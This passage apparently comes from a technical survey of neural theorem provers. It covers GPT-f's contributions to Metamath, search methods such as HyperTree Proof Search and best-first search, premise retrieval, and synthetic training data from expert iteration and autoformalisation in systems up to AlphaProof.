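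Another example is closer to recall than to inventing an expression, though recalling the right theorem at the right moment is still useful. To prove that n − m is a natural number when the integer n is at least m, the model had to restate that conclusion in an equivalent form. It wrote that n − m is an integer and is at least zero. Polu and Sutskever point out that a library theorem states this equivalence and that the model had memorised it.

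A program can also find some missing expressions without guessing. In the proof of 3 + 2 = 5, it could leave B open and look for library theorems that match 5 = B. The definition 5 = (4 + 1) matches, so B becomes (4 + 1). Conventional automated provers fill in variables this way, using a procedure called unification. Carneiro, Brown and Urban (2023), in *Automated Theorem Proving for Metamath*, translated the library for such provers and found cases where unification was enough. For example, the provers derived the inequality √(AB) ≤ (A + B)/2 for positive numbers from a general lemma about averages, after constructing the pair (A, B) in the form the lemma requires. They could not prove the lemma itself.

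### Comparing GPT-f with other provers

Polu and Sutskever compare their 56.22% with MetaGen-IL's 21.16% and describe the two evaluations as close enough to compare directly. Wang and Deng were more cautious about the comparison in the final version of their paper. They had used an older library with 27,218 theorems and limited their prover to five minutes per theorem.

Even on identical theorems, the comparison would not show that a transformer is better than a recurrent network. MetaGen-IL's networks have about 300,000 parameters, while the smallest version of GPT-f has 160 million. GPT-f also used far more computing time in both training and search. Trained on library proofs alone, without pre-training, the smallest version proved 29.22% of the validation theorems, eight points more than MetaGen-IL. Polu and Sutskever attribute this gap to the simpler single-network design, the larger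 number of parameters and the extra computation, but their experiments do not separate these causes. Their comparisons between versions of GPT-f are more reliable because they change one thing at a time and keep the search the same.

Carneiro and his co-authors tested conventional provers on 40,556 problems from a later version of the library. Given only the premises that the human proof uses, the provers together solved 68%, which is more than GPT-f's score. With automatic premise selection, as in a real hammer, they solved 30% after a minute with four selections in parallel. The 30% is the fairer comparison because GPT-f also has to find its own premises. It is about the score of GPT-f's smallest model without pre-training and well below that of the full system, though the full system needed hours of graphics processor time per theorem. The two evaluations used different sets of theorems,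 so small differences between these figures mean little.

Szegedy mentioned a success rate of 70% for his group's prover on HOL Light's library and guessed that HOL Light's theorems were somewhat harder than Metamath's. Nobody had run GPT-f on HOL Light's theorems. Rute regretted that researchers had no common set of problems and suggested that users' experience would be a better test.

### Shorter proofs for the library

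In March 2020, months before the GPT-f paper appeared, Polu told the Metamath mailing list in *Deep Learning powered proof shortening* (Polu, 2020) that OpenAI's models had found proofs much shorter than those in the library. The models had seen only the statements of these theorems. Polu and Sutskever compared the lengths afterwards and checked that the shorter proofs needed no additional axioms. They contributed 23 such proofs in total, which Metamath's maintainers accepted.

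Alexander van der Vekens compared four of the new proofs with the originals, which he had written. The originals took 33, 16, 12 and 5 essential steps, and the new proofs took 16, 10, 7 and 3. Each new proof was shorter mainly because it used one library theorem that his had not, and he found the new proofs easier to understand. He added that he had written the originals in his first year with Metamath. Contributors had recently run a conventional proof-shortening program over the whole library, and it had not found these improvements.

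A day after the announcement, a list member named Benoît found a still shorter proof of one of the theorems. He also asked Polu to try two theorems from geometry, and the prover failed on both. One has a long proof. The other depends on a lemma that the library hardly uses elsewhere, so the model would have had to write the lemma's exact statement from memory or prove the lemma again.

In July, Polu (2020) posted a much larger set in *More proof shortenings from OpenAI's models*. One proof went from 247 steps to 14. This time he had not filtered the results carefully, and members found problems. Some of the new proofs required two variables to be different where the original theorem did not, so they proved a weaker theorem. Another used a definition that contributors are supposed to use only in the library's construction of the complex numbers. Van der Vekens replaced seven proofs in the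 library with versions from this set. The search also revealed that one theorem duplicated another.

Polu and Sutskever believe that theirs was the first deep learning system to contribute proofs to a formal library. They looked for earlier cases in the libraries of HOL Light, Rocq and HOL4 and asked six experts. Wheeler found the claim remarkable, since computers had been producing formal proofs for decades, but he knew of no counterexample. Polu replied that the claim covers only deep learning, a distinction he called "extremely arbitrary". GPT-f's proofs were new proofs of theorems that people had already proved. They showed that a language model could write proofs that the library's own contributors wanted.

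### The online proof assistant

In July 2020 OpenAI also opened an online tool to the Metamath community. Polu (2020) introduced it on the mailing list in *OpenAI Proof Assistant for Metamath*. A user entered a theorem, and the model suggested steps for the open goals. The tool worked with a fixed version of the library, but according to OpenAI's tutorial, users could add a missing theorem as a lemma by linking to a finished proof of it.

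Polu and Sutskever's team formalised more than 200 theorems and exercises with GPT-f, including a problem from the 1972 International Mathematical Olympiad. They found the model most useful for routine steps and for finding library theorems. It often suggested the right theorem with a wrong substitution, which a person could easily correct.

Thierry Arnoux published the first theorem that an outside user had proved with the tool. He entered the first and least obvious step himself and found the model's suggestions for the rest quite good. Another user, Jon P, noticed that the model kept proposing the transitivity law, though this often worked. Jon P got stuck on a practice problem in basic algebra. Polu solved part of it but had to suggest several steps and look up one theorem himself. He explained that the models were still weak at algebraic manipulations because the library has few examples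 of them.

OpenAI did not release the model and offered access only through its own servers. In May 2023 Jon P told the mailing list that, as far as he had heard, the company had closed the tool because too few people used it, and that the team had moved on to Lean.

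## Searching for a proof: which step to try and which lemma to use

GPT-f keeps open goals in a queue and ranks each one separately, but a proof step helps only if every goal it leaves can be proved. In 2022, researchers at Meta built a search that works on partial proofs as a whole instead. Other groups gave language models a way to look up library theorems, which GPT-f had to recall from its training. Researchers still disagree about how much elaborate search adds once the language model is good.

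### Proof trees

The root of a finished proof tree is the theorem. Each goal has exactly one tactic below it, and each tactic has below it all the goals it leaves. Every branch ends in a tactic that leaves no goals.

*HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) uses a small example from Lean, a proof by induction on k that if n ≤ m, then n + k ≤ m + k.

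```
n + k ≤ m + k
└─ induction k
   ├─ n + 0 ≤ m + 0
   │  └─ exact h₀                 no goals left
   └─ n + (k + 1) ≤ m + (k + 1)
      └─ rw nat.succ_le_succ_iff
         └─ n + k ≤ m + k
            └─ exact k_ih         no goals left
```

Here `h₀` is the hypothesis n ≤ m, and `k_ih` is the induction hypothesis, which Lean supplies for the second case. The `rw` step removes the "+ 1" from both sides.

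While the search is running, a goal can have many tactics below it, because the prover does not yet know which one works. Researchers call this larger structure an AND/OR tree. A goal needs one working tactic (OR), and a tactic needs proofs of all its goals (AND). Lample and colleagues define the status of a goal as follows:

- A goal is solved if at least one of its tactics leaves no goals or only solved goals.
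- A goal is invalid if the prover has tried tactics on it and each one either failed in the proof assistant or left an invalid goal.
- Any other goal is unsolved.

An invalid goal may still be true, since the prover has tried only the tactics that the model happened to write.

A prover can work on the two cases of the induction separately, which *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) calls factorised search. In linear search, each node of the tree holds all the open goals. Factorised search must still keep goals together when they share a blank. For example, applying the transitivity law to 3 + 2 = 5 in Lean leaves the goals 3 + 2 = ?b and ?b = 5, where ?b is still to be chosen, and any choice made in one goal also applies to the other.

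### Best-first search and Monte Carlo tree search

GPT-f uses best-first search. Each goal's score is fixed when the goal enters the queue, so even if everything below a goal turns out badly, the priority of its siblings doesn't change.

Monte Carlo tree search makes repeated passes down from the root of the search tree. After each pass, it carries the value of what it found back up the tree, which changes the choices in later passes. Holophrasm used a form of this method, and AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, made it famous.

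In the usual form of Monte Carlo tree search, each pass follows a single path, so when a tactic produces two goals, the pass has to pick one of them. This suits chess, where a player can concentrate on the opponent's most likely replies. In a proof, every goal must be proved, so one goal with no proof makes the whole branch useless. If that goal looks easy, the search may take a long time to visit it.

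### HyperTree Proof Search

Lample and colleagues changed the method so that each pass covers every goal a tactic leaves. A pass has three stages.

1. **Selection.** Starting at the theorem, the program picks one tactic for each goal it reaches and continues into all the goals below that tactic. The result is a partial proof tree whose ends are solved or not yet expanded. For a goal g, the program picks the tactic t with the highest value of

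   Q(g, t) + c · P(t | g) · √N(g) / (1 + N(g, t)).

Q is the average value from earlier passes, P is the probability the policy assigned to the tactic, N(g) and N(g, t) count visits to the goal and to the tactic, and c is a constant.

2. **Expansion.** The policy writes several tactics for each unexpanded goal in the selected tree. The proof assistant runs them, and the program keeps the valid ones and the goals they leave. If a goal already occurs elsewhere in the search, the program reuses it.

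3. **Backing up.** A solved goal at the end of a branch gets the value 1 and an invalid one 0. The rest get the value function's estimate. The value of a goal further up is the product of the values of the goals below its selected tactic.

Suppose tactic A leaves two goals, valued 0.9 and 0.5, and tactic B leaves one goal, valued 0.5. A scores 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, slightly less than B's 0.5. If the policy gave both tactics the same probability and each has had one visit, the next pass goes through B. If that pass reaches a harder goal, valued 0.2, B's average drops to (0.5 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.35, and the following pass goes through A, working on both of its goals. If this pass closes the first goal and reaches a new goal valued 0.6 under the second, it scores 1 × 0.6 = 0.6, and A's average rises to (0.45 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.525.

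Multiplying the values assumes that the goals are independent, an assumption Lample and colleagues make for simplicity. Goals from the same tactic often need similar ideas, so a prover that can prove one can probably prove the other, and the product is then too low. Some later systems estimate the number of steps remaining and give a tactic the value of its hardest goal. In the example, taking the minimum would give A and B the same value, 0.5.

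Lample and colleagues use one network as both policy and value function, as in GPT-f, but they label its training data differently. GPT-f counted a goal as a failure whenever its search had not proved it. Lample and colleagues instead label frequently visited unsolved goals with the search's estimate of their value, and label only invalid goals 0.

They also trained the network while the searches were running. Provers sent each new proof to the training machines and fetched an updated model every five minutes, whereas GPT-f finished a full round of searches before retraining. Less frequent updates gave worse results. The training data contained only the shortest proof found for each theorem. Training on every proof instead lowered the score on Metamath validation theorems from 68.6% to 57.4%.

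| System | Metamath test theorems (32 attempts) | miniF2F test problems in Lean (64 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-f | 56.2% | 36.6% |
| HyperTree Proof Search, human proofs only | 61.2% | 35.3% |
| HyperTree Proof Search after online training | 72.4% | 40.6% |

The benchmark miniF2F has 488 problems, mostly from school and olympiad competitions, with 244 in the test set. The GPT-f in the Lean column is a later version that OpenAI trained for Lean. This version and the 40.6% model were trained on the same extra problems. A third model, trained on miniF2F's validation problems, reached 41.0%. Lample and colleagues also report 82.6% on Metamath's validation theorems, but their system had been trained on the statements of those theorems, without their proofs.

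The five-point lead in the second row of the Metamath column can't be credited to the search alone, because the network was smaller than GPT-f's and pre-trained on different text, and the two groups drew their own test theorems. In a cleaner comparison within the paper, removing the value function from both training and search lowered the system's score on Metamath test theorems from 57.4% to 52.2%, with eight attempts each. GPT-f's stricter labels also gave 57.4%, so the new labels made no difference there, although they helped greatly on a separate set of algebraic and trigonometric identities.

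### Thor: handing the premises to a hammer

A model that picks the right goal can still fail because it cannot name the theorem that closes it. *Thor* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2022) reported that, in Isabelle, proof steps that cited no premises advanced the proof 28.2% of the time, while steps that cited premises did so only 1.9% of the time. Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs had more than 200,000 theorems, too many for the model to memorise or to fit into its input.

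Isabelle already had a tool for choosing premises, called Sledgehammer. Jiang and colleagues ran it on the goals in their training data and, wherever it succeeded, replaced the human step with a special token that means "call Sledgehammer". The trained model wrote ordinary steps and sometimes this token. When it wrote the token, the program ran Sledgehammer for up to 30 seconds. The model therefore learned when to call Sledgehammer, which chose the premises.

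On 3,000 test theorems from the archive, the language model alone proved 39.0% and Sledgehammer alone proved 25.7%. At least one of them proved 48.8%. Thor, which lets the model call Sledgehammer during a proof, proved 57.0%, so at least 8.2% of the theorems were proved only when the two tools worked within one proof. For a lemma about the size of a balanced tree, for example, the model chose the induction and the simplifications, and Sledgehammer proved the remaining goals. The model had the same size and search settings with and without Sledgehammer, so this is a fair test of adding it, except that Sledgehammer uses extra processor time. On miniF2F, adding Sledgehammer raised the model's score from 24.2% to 29.9%.

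### ReProver: looking lemmas up

*LeanDojo* (Yang, Swope and colleagues, 2023) presents ReProver, a prover whose language model still chooses which premises to use, but from a list it is given. ReProver turns the current goal and every available premise into vectors and ranks the premises by cosine similarity to the goal. The language model receives the goal and the top 100 premises, cut off at a fixed length, and writes the next tactic. A best-first search builds the proof from these tactics.

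They improved the ranking in two ways. First, they considered only the premises available to each theorem, which in Lean are those that come earlier in its own file or in imported files. This cut the candidates from 130,262 to an average of 33,160. Second, they trained the retriever on wrong premises from the same file as the right one, because it had often confused the two. Even so, the top ten results contained only 38.4% of the premises used in human-written proofs, compared with 17.2% for a standard keyword search.

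Lean files often contain blocks of near-identical theorems, and a random split puts some of a block in the training data and the rest in the test set. Yang and colleagues therefore also used a second split, in which every test proof uses at least one premise that no training proof uses. Each prover had one ten-minute attempt per theorem.

| Prover | Random split | Split with new premises |
|---|---|---|
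| ReProver | 51.2% | 26.3% |
| Same approach without retrieval | 47.6% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 writing tactics, without further training | 29.0% | 7.4% |
| Lean's automatic tactic `tidy` | 23.8% | 5.3% |

Retrieval added only three to four points on either split. Changing the split halved the scores of both trained models, which suggests that random splits, including those used for GPT-f, made provers look better than they were.

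Later work searched for all the lemmas of a proof at once. *LeanSearch v2* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of proving that (xᵖ − 1)/(x − 1) cannot be factored over the integers when p is prime. Mathlib has a theorem about cyclotomic polynomials that proves this in one step, but the statement doesn't mention them. The system has a language model sketch a proof, searches for a lemma for each step, and revises the sketch if the library has nothing suitable. On 69 research-level theorems, it found 46.1% of the needed groups of premises in its top ten results, compared with 9.3% for methods like ReProver's, which retrieve premises for one goal at a time.

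With the prover held fixed, Gao and colleagues' retriever raised the success rate from 4% to 20%, while the next-best retriever reached 16%. The test sets had 50 and 100 problems, so the gap between the two retrievers is a few problems at most. Gao and colleagues add that a strong agent can make up for poor retrieval by searching repeatedly or by proving the missing lemma itself.

### The case against elaborate search

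Xin, Xi and colleagues (2025) argued in *BFS-Prover* that provers do not need value functions or Monte Carlo tree search. Unlike a game of chess, which ends in a win, a loss or a draw, a failed proof attempt can go on forever, so it is hard to judge how well an unfinished attempt is going. A value function also roughly doubles the number of calls to the network.

They kept best-first search and corrected its bias against long proofs, which comes from adding up log-probabilities. BFS-Prover divides the sum by a power of the path's length L:

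score = (ln p₁ + … + ln p_L) / L^α.

With α = 0 this is GPT-f's ordering, which ranks a path of ten steps, each with probability 0.5, about equal to a single step with probability 0.001. With α = 0.5 the ten-step path scores −2.19 and the single step −6.91, so the longer path ranks well ahead. Xin and colleagues put most of their remaining effort into the policy. They trained it on proofs from ten rounds of search over about 900,000 statements, and then on pairs of tactics, one that worked and one that Lean rejected.

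The table shows their comparison on miniF2F's test problems. The budget is the number of calls to the model allowed per problem.

| Prover | Value function | Search | Budget (millions) | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | no | Monte Carlo tree search | 0.2 | 63.5% |
| InternLM2.5-StepProver | yes | best-first | 4.9 | 65.9% |
| HunyuanProver | yes | best-first | 1.9 | 68.4% |
| BFS-Prover | no | best-first | 2.5 | 70.8% |

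Pooling the proofs from runs with three values of α gave 72.95%. These results show that a well-trained policy with a simple search could lead the field in early 2025. A value function might still have helped, because the four provers have different networks and training data, and Xin and colleagues do not report a run of BFS-Prover with one. The comparison is even weaker evidence about Monte Carlo tree search, because the only prover in the table that uses it writes whole proofs and had a twelfth of BFS-Prover's budget.

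The successor, described in *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search…* (2025), kept best-first search and reached 95.08% with a second model that plans the proof. Kripner and Straka report scores of 82.4% and 86.1% without the planner, for two network sizes. AlphaProof and *Aristotle* (2025), both built for olympiad-level problems, still use a more elaborate method that combines Monte Carlo tree search with a learned value function.

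### What step-by-step search still added in 2026

*REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested a prover with every value estimate set to zero and the rest of the system unchanged, an experiment missing from the BFS-Prover paper. The prover has 1.7 billion parameters and uses Monte Carlo tree search. In 32 attempts, it solved 195 of miniF2F's 244 test problems with its value estimates and 193 without them, when its proofs were slightly longer on average (17.4 steps against 16.5). More search also helped little, as 16 times as many passes raised the number of solved problems from 188 to 195. Replacing the neural premise retriever with one of two rule-based ones had a much larger effect, lowering the count to 185 or 165, although the policy had trained with the neural retriever and may have adapted to it.

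This may not support Xin and colleagues, because Wang and colleagues removed the value function only at test time, after the policy had learned from proofs found by value-guided searches. Lample and colleagues removed it from training too, and lost five points. A value function may matter mainly for finding good training data, or a stronger policy may make it less useful. Neither experiment distinguishes between these explanations.

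Training also led the model to pack several tactics, including automatic solvers, into one step, so the search involves fewer choices. On problems that both the early and the final model solved, the average proof shrank from 21.7 steps to 5.2, while the typical step grew from 19 characters to 66 and took Lean more than three times as long to run.

Kripner and Straka defend factorised search because it needs less computation. Their small network, trained from scratch, solved 50.8% of the same benchmark with about a ninetieth of the computation that HyperTree Proof Search used. They acknowledge that large models writing whole proofs score up to 99.6%, and say it is still unknown whether small models with search can compete when given the same amount of computation.

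Other systems apply the same search to larger pieces of proof. In *VERITAS* (2026), each node of the tree is a partial proof that Lean has accepted. If Lean rejects a complete attempt, the program keeps the steps before the first error and continues from the remaining goal. *Compile to Compress* (2026) uses a value function to choose which failed proof to revise next, and the prover agent LEAP keeps a graph of lemmas.

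*Symbolic Search Is Not Exhausted* (Xu, 2026) presents ViaLean, a prover that uses no language model. ViaLean generates candidate steps by fixed rules and sorts them into kinds, such as rewriting, contradiction and case splits. It takes candidates from each kind in turn, so that the many possible rewrites don't crowd out the other kinds. It also merges goals that differ only in their variable names, looks a few steps ahead before choosing a step, and finishes easy goals with Mathlib's automatic tactics. With one attempt per problem, it solved 50.0% of miniF2F's test problems (122 of 244), compared with 41.0% for HyperTree Proof Search in 2022, which used a trained network and 64 attempts.

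For comparison, Xu cites 32.4% for Lean's recent automatic tactic `grind` and 18.0% for the older `tidy`, each measured by other researchers under their own settings. Xu describes a plan to test ViaLean with parts switched off, under equal budgets, but gives no results, so it is unclear how much of the 50.0% comes from the new search and how much from the automatic tactics it calls. The prover also has an interface through which a language model could suggest lemmas or choose where to search, but Xu reports no scores with a model attached.

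## Training on proofs and problems that people did not write

Every search described so far depends on a network that writes good proof steps, but people have written few formal proofs for such a network to learn from. *Proof Artifact Co-training for Theorem Proving with Language Models* (Han, Rute and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that one megabyte of formal mathematics takes a person about two and a half years to write. At that rate, Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs, one of the largest collections at about 180 megabytes, represents about 450 years of work. *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the whole archive would make up less than 0.18% of the training data of Codex, OpenAI's language model for code.

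A large network soon overfits so little data. When Han and colleagues trained a model with 837 million parameters on human-written Lean tactics, its predictions on held-out proofs were best after about a billion tokens. Researchers have since found four ways to get more training data:

- Proof artifact co-training creates extra exercises from the proofs that people have already written.
- Expert iteration has the model search for proofs, trains it on those it finds, and repeats.
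- Autoformalisation translates ordinary mathematical problems into formal statements, which a prover can then try to prove.
- Large-scale reinforcement learning, as in Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, runs a loop like expert iteration continuously over millions of translated problems.

### More exercises from the same proofs

A Lean tactic is short, but the proof term that it builds contains details the author never wrote, such as the exact premises used and their arguments. A simple example is a term that proves that "P and Q" implies "Q and P":

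```lean
fun P Q ⟨hp, hq⟩ ↦ ⟨hq, hp⟩
```

This term takes a proof `hp` of P and a proof `hq` of Q and returns them in the opposite order. A program can turn it into exercises by hiding part of it. If the program hides `hq`, one exercise is to fill the gap and another is to state what the missing part must prove, which is Q. Han and colleagues generated nine kinds of exercise in this way from the terms in Mathlib. In others, the model must predict the next theorem to apply, the hypotheses that the hidden part needs, or a theorem's name from its statement.

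They mixed these exercises with the ordinary task of predicting the next tactic and tested the model on 3,071 Mathlib theorems it had not trained on.

| Training | Test theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Human tactics only | 32.2% |
| Human tactics only, with a standard method against overfitting | 33.6% |
| Extra exercises first, then human tactics | 44.0% |
| Extra exercises and human tactics mixed | 48.4% |

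The second row suggests that the exercises taught the model something about proofs, because reducing overfitting alone gained little. With the mixed data, the model could train on 71 billion tokens before it started to overfit.

Because random splits are easy tests, Han and colleagues also tested their model on the 2,807 theorems that contributors added to Mathlib in the five weeks after the team collected its data. The model proved 37.1% of them, and `tidy` proved 21.8%. The new theorems often used definitions that were not in the model's training data, but `refl`, which proves statements that are true by definition, was enough to prove 11.6% of them.

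Co-training cannot add new theorems, and Han and colleagues warned that a prover restricted to a fixed set of theorems would eventually run out of things to learn, however well it used them.

### Expert iteration and the range of difficulty

GPT-f had already trained on its own proofs for two rounds. Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, moved the system to Lean and made this loop the centre of the training. Each round has three steps:

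1. The current model searches for a proof of every statement in a fixed set, usually once per statement.
2. A program collects the proofs from all rounds so far and removes duplicate steps.
3. A fresh copy of the starting model trains on these steps and the human tactics from Mathlib, and becomes the current model.

"Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning" also changed the value function. GPT-f estimated whether a goal was provable, while the new model estimates how many steps the proof will take and gives a higher value to goals with shorter expected proofs. The change raised the share of Mathlib validation theorems proved in one attempt only from 55.6% to 56.3%.

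Eight rounds on Mathlib's 25,000 training theorems then raised the score from 56.3% to 62.6%. The model already had a human proof of each training theorem, but it found different proofs of many and proved some harder theorems in later rounds. The share of training theorems it could prove rose from 67.8% to 76.0%, and the average proof length fell from 4.8 to 4.0 steps. By the end, more than 90% of the training data came from the model's own searches.

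The loop works only if the statements vary in difficulty. A chess program that plays against itself always has an opponent of its own strength, so its games are never far too hard or too easy. A theorem prover has only a list of statements. It learns nothing from those so hard that the search finds no proof, and little from very easy ones. The useful statements are those the model can just barely prove, because training on them helps it prove slightly harder ones.

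Polu and colleagues tested this idea on inequalities, whose difficulty they could control. Their program combined well-known inequalities, such as the one between the arithmetic and geometric means, to generate 5,600 statements without proofs, 800 at each depth of composition from zero to six. They also gave the model proofs of 100 easy examples. With retraining between rounds of proof search, the model learned from easier statements and proved six of the 800 at depth six, although it had no example proof at that depth. Without retraining, it proved none at that depth, however many attempts it made.

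For competition problems, Polu and colleagues formalised 327 statements by hand, mostly textbook exercises for students preparing for contests. Writing a statement takes much less work than writing its proof. The table shows the results with 64 attempts per problem.

| Model | Mathlib test theorems | miniF2F validation | miniF2F test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before expert iteration | 73.7% | 41.2% | 33.6% |
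| Expert iteration on Mathlib | 77.1% | 44.1% | 35.2% |
| Expert iteration on Mathlib, inequalities and the 327 problems | 76.3% | 47.3% | 36.6% |

The gain on miniF2F's test set was three percentage points, or about seven problems, and the full run took the equivalent of about 2,000 days on one Nvidia A100 graphics processor. The model proved only 100 of the 327 exercises, which Polu and colleagues took as a sign that the set had too few problems between the easy and the hard ones. They also found that the model could rarely put together more than two or three non-trivial steps. They suggested that machine translation of problems written in ordinary language could eventually supply more formal statements.

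Expert iteration also improves much newer provers. *FormalML* (2025), a benchmark of intermediate goals from machine learning theory, describes one round with DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, two provers from 2025 that write whole proofs. Each made eight attempts at each of 88,174 problems extracted from Lean libraries, then trained on its correct proofs. Their scores on the benchmark rose substantially, mainly when they had one attempt per problem.

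### Translating problems by machine

Mathematics problems with exact conditions and a definite answer are plentiful on the web. Wu and colleagues showed Codex a few examples of problems with Isabelle translations and asked it to translate more. One was a 1987 olympiad problem, which asks for a proof that no function f from the non-negative integers to themselves satisfies f(f(n)) = n + 1987 for every n. Codex wrote:

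```
theorem
fixes f :: "nat ⇒ nat"
assumes "∀n. f (f n) = n + 1987"
shows False
```

This translation is correct. It expresses that no such function exists by assuming that one does and making a contradiction the goal. Wu and colleagues searched the web for this and similar translations and found no copies. Another problem mentioned a linear function, and Codex wrote `linear f`, as if Isabelle already had the right definition under that name. Codex translated the problem correctly after the prompt included an example about the equation of a line.

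Wu and colleagues checked 150 of Codex's translations by hand and found 38 of them perfect. The most common fault, in 46 cases, was failing to match an ordinary phrase such as "the greatest possible value" with the right Isabelle definition.

They then used the translations to train Thor, the Isabelle prover that calls Sledgehammer. Codex translated 3,908 competition problems, and Isabelle accepted 3,363 of them as well-formed statements. Thor proved 782 of these in the first round of expert iteration and 1,011 in the second. Its score on miniF2F's test problems rose from 29.9% to 34.0% after the first round and 35.2% after the second. Training on these statements helped even though, judging by the sample, most of them did not mean the same thing as the original problems.

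### DeepSeek-Prover and its filters

Xin, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-Prover*, did the same in Lean on a much larger scale. They are a different group from the one behind BFS-Prover, whose first author is also named Xin. They collected 869,659 school and undergraduate problems from the web, mostly in algebra and number theory. A seven-billion-parameter model translated the problems and wrote the proofs, each in one output.

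Two filters removed bad statements. In the first, the model rated each statement on a five-point scale from "excellent" to "poor", and the program dropped those with the lowest two grades. This mainly removed statements that were too simple.

The second filter looked for hypotheses that contradict each other. One translation assumed that z² = −1, z³ = −1 and z⁶ = 1 for every complex number z. This is impossible, so any conclusion follows from it. To find such cases, the program replaced the conclusion with `False` and asked the model for a proof. In this example the proof takes one line, because setting z = 1 gives 1 = −1. Wang and Deng could not rule out contradictory hypotheses among MetaGen's synthetic theorems. DeepSeek's filter finds only the contradictions that the model can prove. The two filters left 712,073 statements.

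At least 20% of the remaining statements were false. A prover can waste its whole budget on a false statement, so the program tried to prove each statement and its negation at the same time, and stopped when either attempt succeeded. Both kinds of proof became training data. The improved model then translated the problems again, and the cycle continued until the gains were small.

The score on miniF2F's test problems rose from 34.0% in the initial round to 46.3% after four more, with 128 attempts per problem. The final dataset had about eight million statements with proofs. Xin, Guo and colleagues also compared different training data, again with 128 attempts:

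| Training data | miniF2F test |
|---|---|
| No formal proofs (the starting model) | 27.5% |
| Mathlib | 31.2% |
| Translated statements with low ratings | 38.1% |
| Translated statements with high ratings | 42.6% |

The translated data was about 13 times as large as the Mathlib data, so the table does not show whether training on a translated problem helps more than training on a Mathlib theorem of the same length. The translated problems are also much more similar to miniF2F problems than Mathlib theorems are. Adding data kept helping, but by less as the dataset grew. In a separate comparison, increasing the number of proofs from 1,000 to 100,000 raised the score from 24.2% to 37.7%, and increasing it to eight million raised the score only to 40.2%.

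### Why a wrong translation can still be useful

Suppose the problem is to prove that x² > x for every real number x greater than 1, and the translation leaves out the condition on x. The formal statement is then false, because 0² is not greater than 0. A prover can still prove the negation, that some real number x does not satisfy x² > x. It must supply such a number, for example 0, which is the same kind of step as `use s + t` in the proof about even numbers.

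A proof that Lean accepts is a correct proof of the formal statement, even if that statement mistranslates the original problem, so every step in the proof is a valid training example. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason AlphaProof could train on every translation, faithful or not.

Some bad statements harm training. Contradictory hypotheses teach a model to look for contradictions instead of proving the conclusion, and trivial statements waste computing time. DeepSeek's ratings measured how interesting a statement was, not how closely it matched the original problem, so the comparison above does not show how much more a faithful translation helps. Faithfulness matters far more for theorems people want to rely on than for training data.

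### Pythagoras-Prover: changed statements and unchecked proofs

By 2026, open models were good enough at formalising and proving to produce most of the training data for new ones. *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two provers built this way, with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters. An existing model translated problems into Lean, and another model translated each Lean statement back into ordinary language. The pipeline discarded the statement if this back-translation did not match the original problem. Unlike DeepSeek's filters, this check tests faithfulness directly, although it relies on a language model's judgement. The open prover Goedel-Prover-V2-32B then attempted the proofs, and Lean checked them.

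Leang and colleagues sorted the resulting 800,000 or so examples into easy, medium and hard, and trained the models on them in that order. To make the easy examples, a language model read Lean's error message when a translation or proof failed and wrote a simpler problem about the step that had gone wrong. For the hard examples, they had a model write variations on competition problems, and they saved the originals for reinforcement learning.

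Checking proofs in Lean limited how much data Leang and colleagues could produce, so they skipped it in the next stage. A language model made new statements from each existing one by simplifying it, generalising it, proposing a lemma for it, isolating a step of its proof, and rewording it. Their own prover then wrote one proof for each new statement, and they checked only that the proof referred to the right statement. They used unchecked proofs because earlier work on writing code had found that a model can improve by training on its own unchecked answers. When they later ran Lean on a random sample of 2,000 of these proofs, 87.8% passed.

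With 32 attempts per problem, the smaller model solved 86.1% of miniF2F's test problems, compared with 82.4% for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which has 671 billion parameters. Part of this difference of about nine problems may come from the benchmark, since Leang and colleagues used a corrected version and took the 82.4% figure from DeepSeek's own paper. The smaller model also benefited from training data written by larger models. The 32-billion-parameter version solved 93.0% with 2,048 attempts. Reinforcement learning added little, which Leang and colleagues attribute to the quality of the earlier training data.

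### AlphaProof: the network and the search

AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's method to proofs in Lean. The network has three billion parameters. One part reads the current goal, a second writes tactics, and a third estimates the value of the goal. Before reinforcement learning, the network trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 pairs of goals and tactics from Mathlib.

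The reward is −1 for every tactic, so the best proof is the shortest. If a tactic leaves several goals, only the longest branch below it counts. In the induction proof from the previous section, one branch takes one tactic and the other takes two, so the total reward is −1 for `induction` plus −2 for the longer branch, or −3, although the proof has four tactics. This encourages the system to split a goal into parts of similar difficulty.

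The search chooses tactics with much the same formula as HyperTree Proof Search, but it calculates the value term differently:

Q = γ^(−V − 1),

where V is the search's current estimate of the reward still to come and γ is a constant below one. If one tactic remains, V is −1 and Q is 1. If five remain, and γ is 0.9 for the sake of illustration, Q is 0.9⁴, or 0.66.

Unlike HyperTree Proof Search, AlphaProof follows only one goal in each pass when a tactic leaves several, and it prefers the unproved goal that looks hardest. It also samples more tactics for goals that it visits often and merges tactics that lead to the same result.

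### Eighty million problems

Hubert and colleagues fine-tuned Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate problems into Lean. Experts first formalised about 2,500 problems by hand. The model then produced new translations of problems that already had an expert version, and AlphaProof tried to prove each one equivalent to the expert's. Translations that passed this check went back into the training data, which grew to about 70,000 examples. On 50 representative olympiad problems, the final model produced a correct translation 60% of the time, but only 33% of the time in combinatorics.

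The model translated about one million problems many times each, producing about 80 million formal statements. Translating a problem several times made it more likely that at least one version was correct. If a problem asked for an answer, such as all numbers with some property, the translation included a plausible answer.

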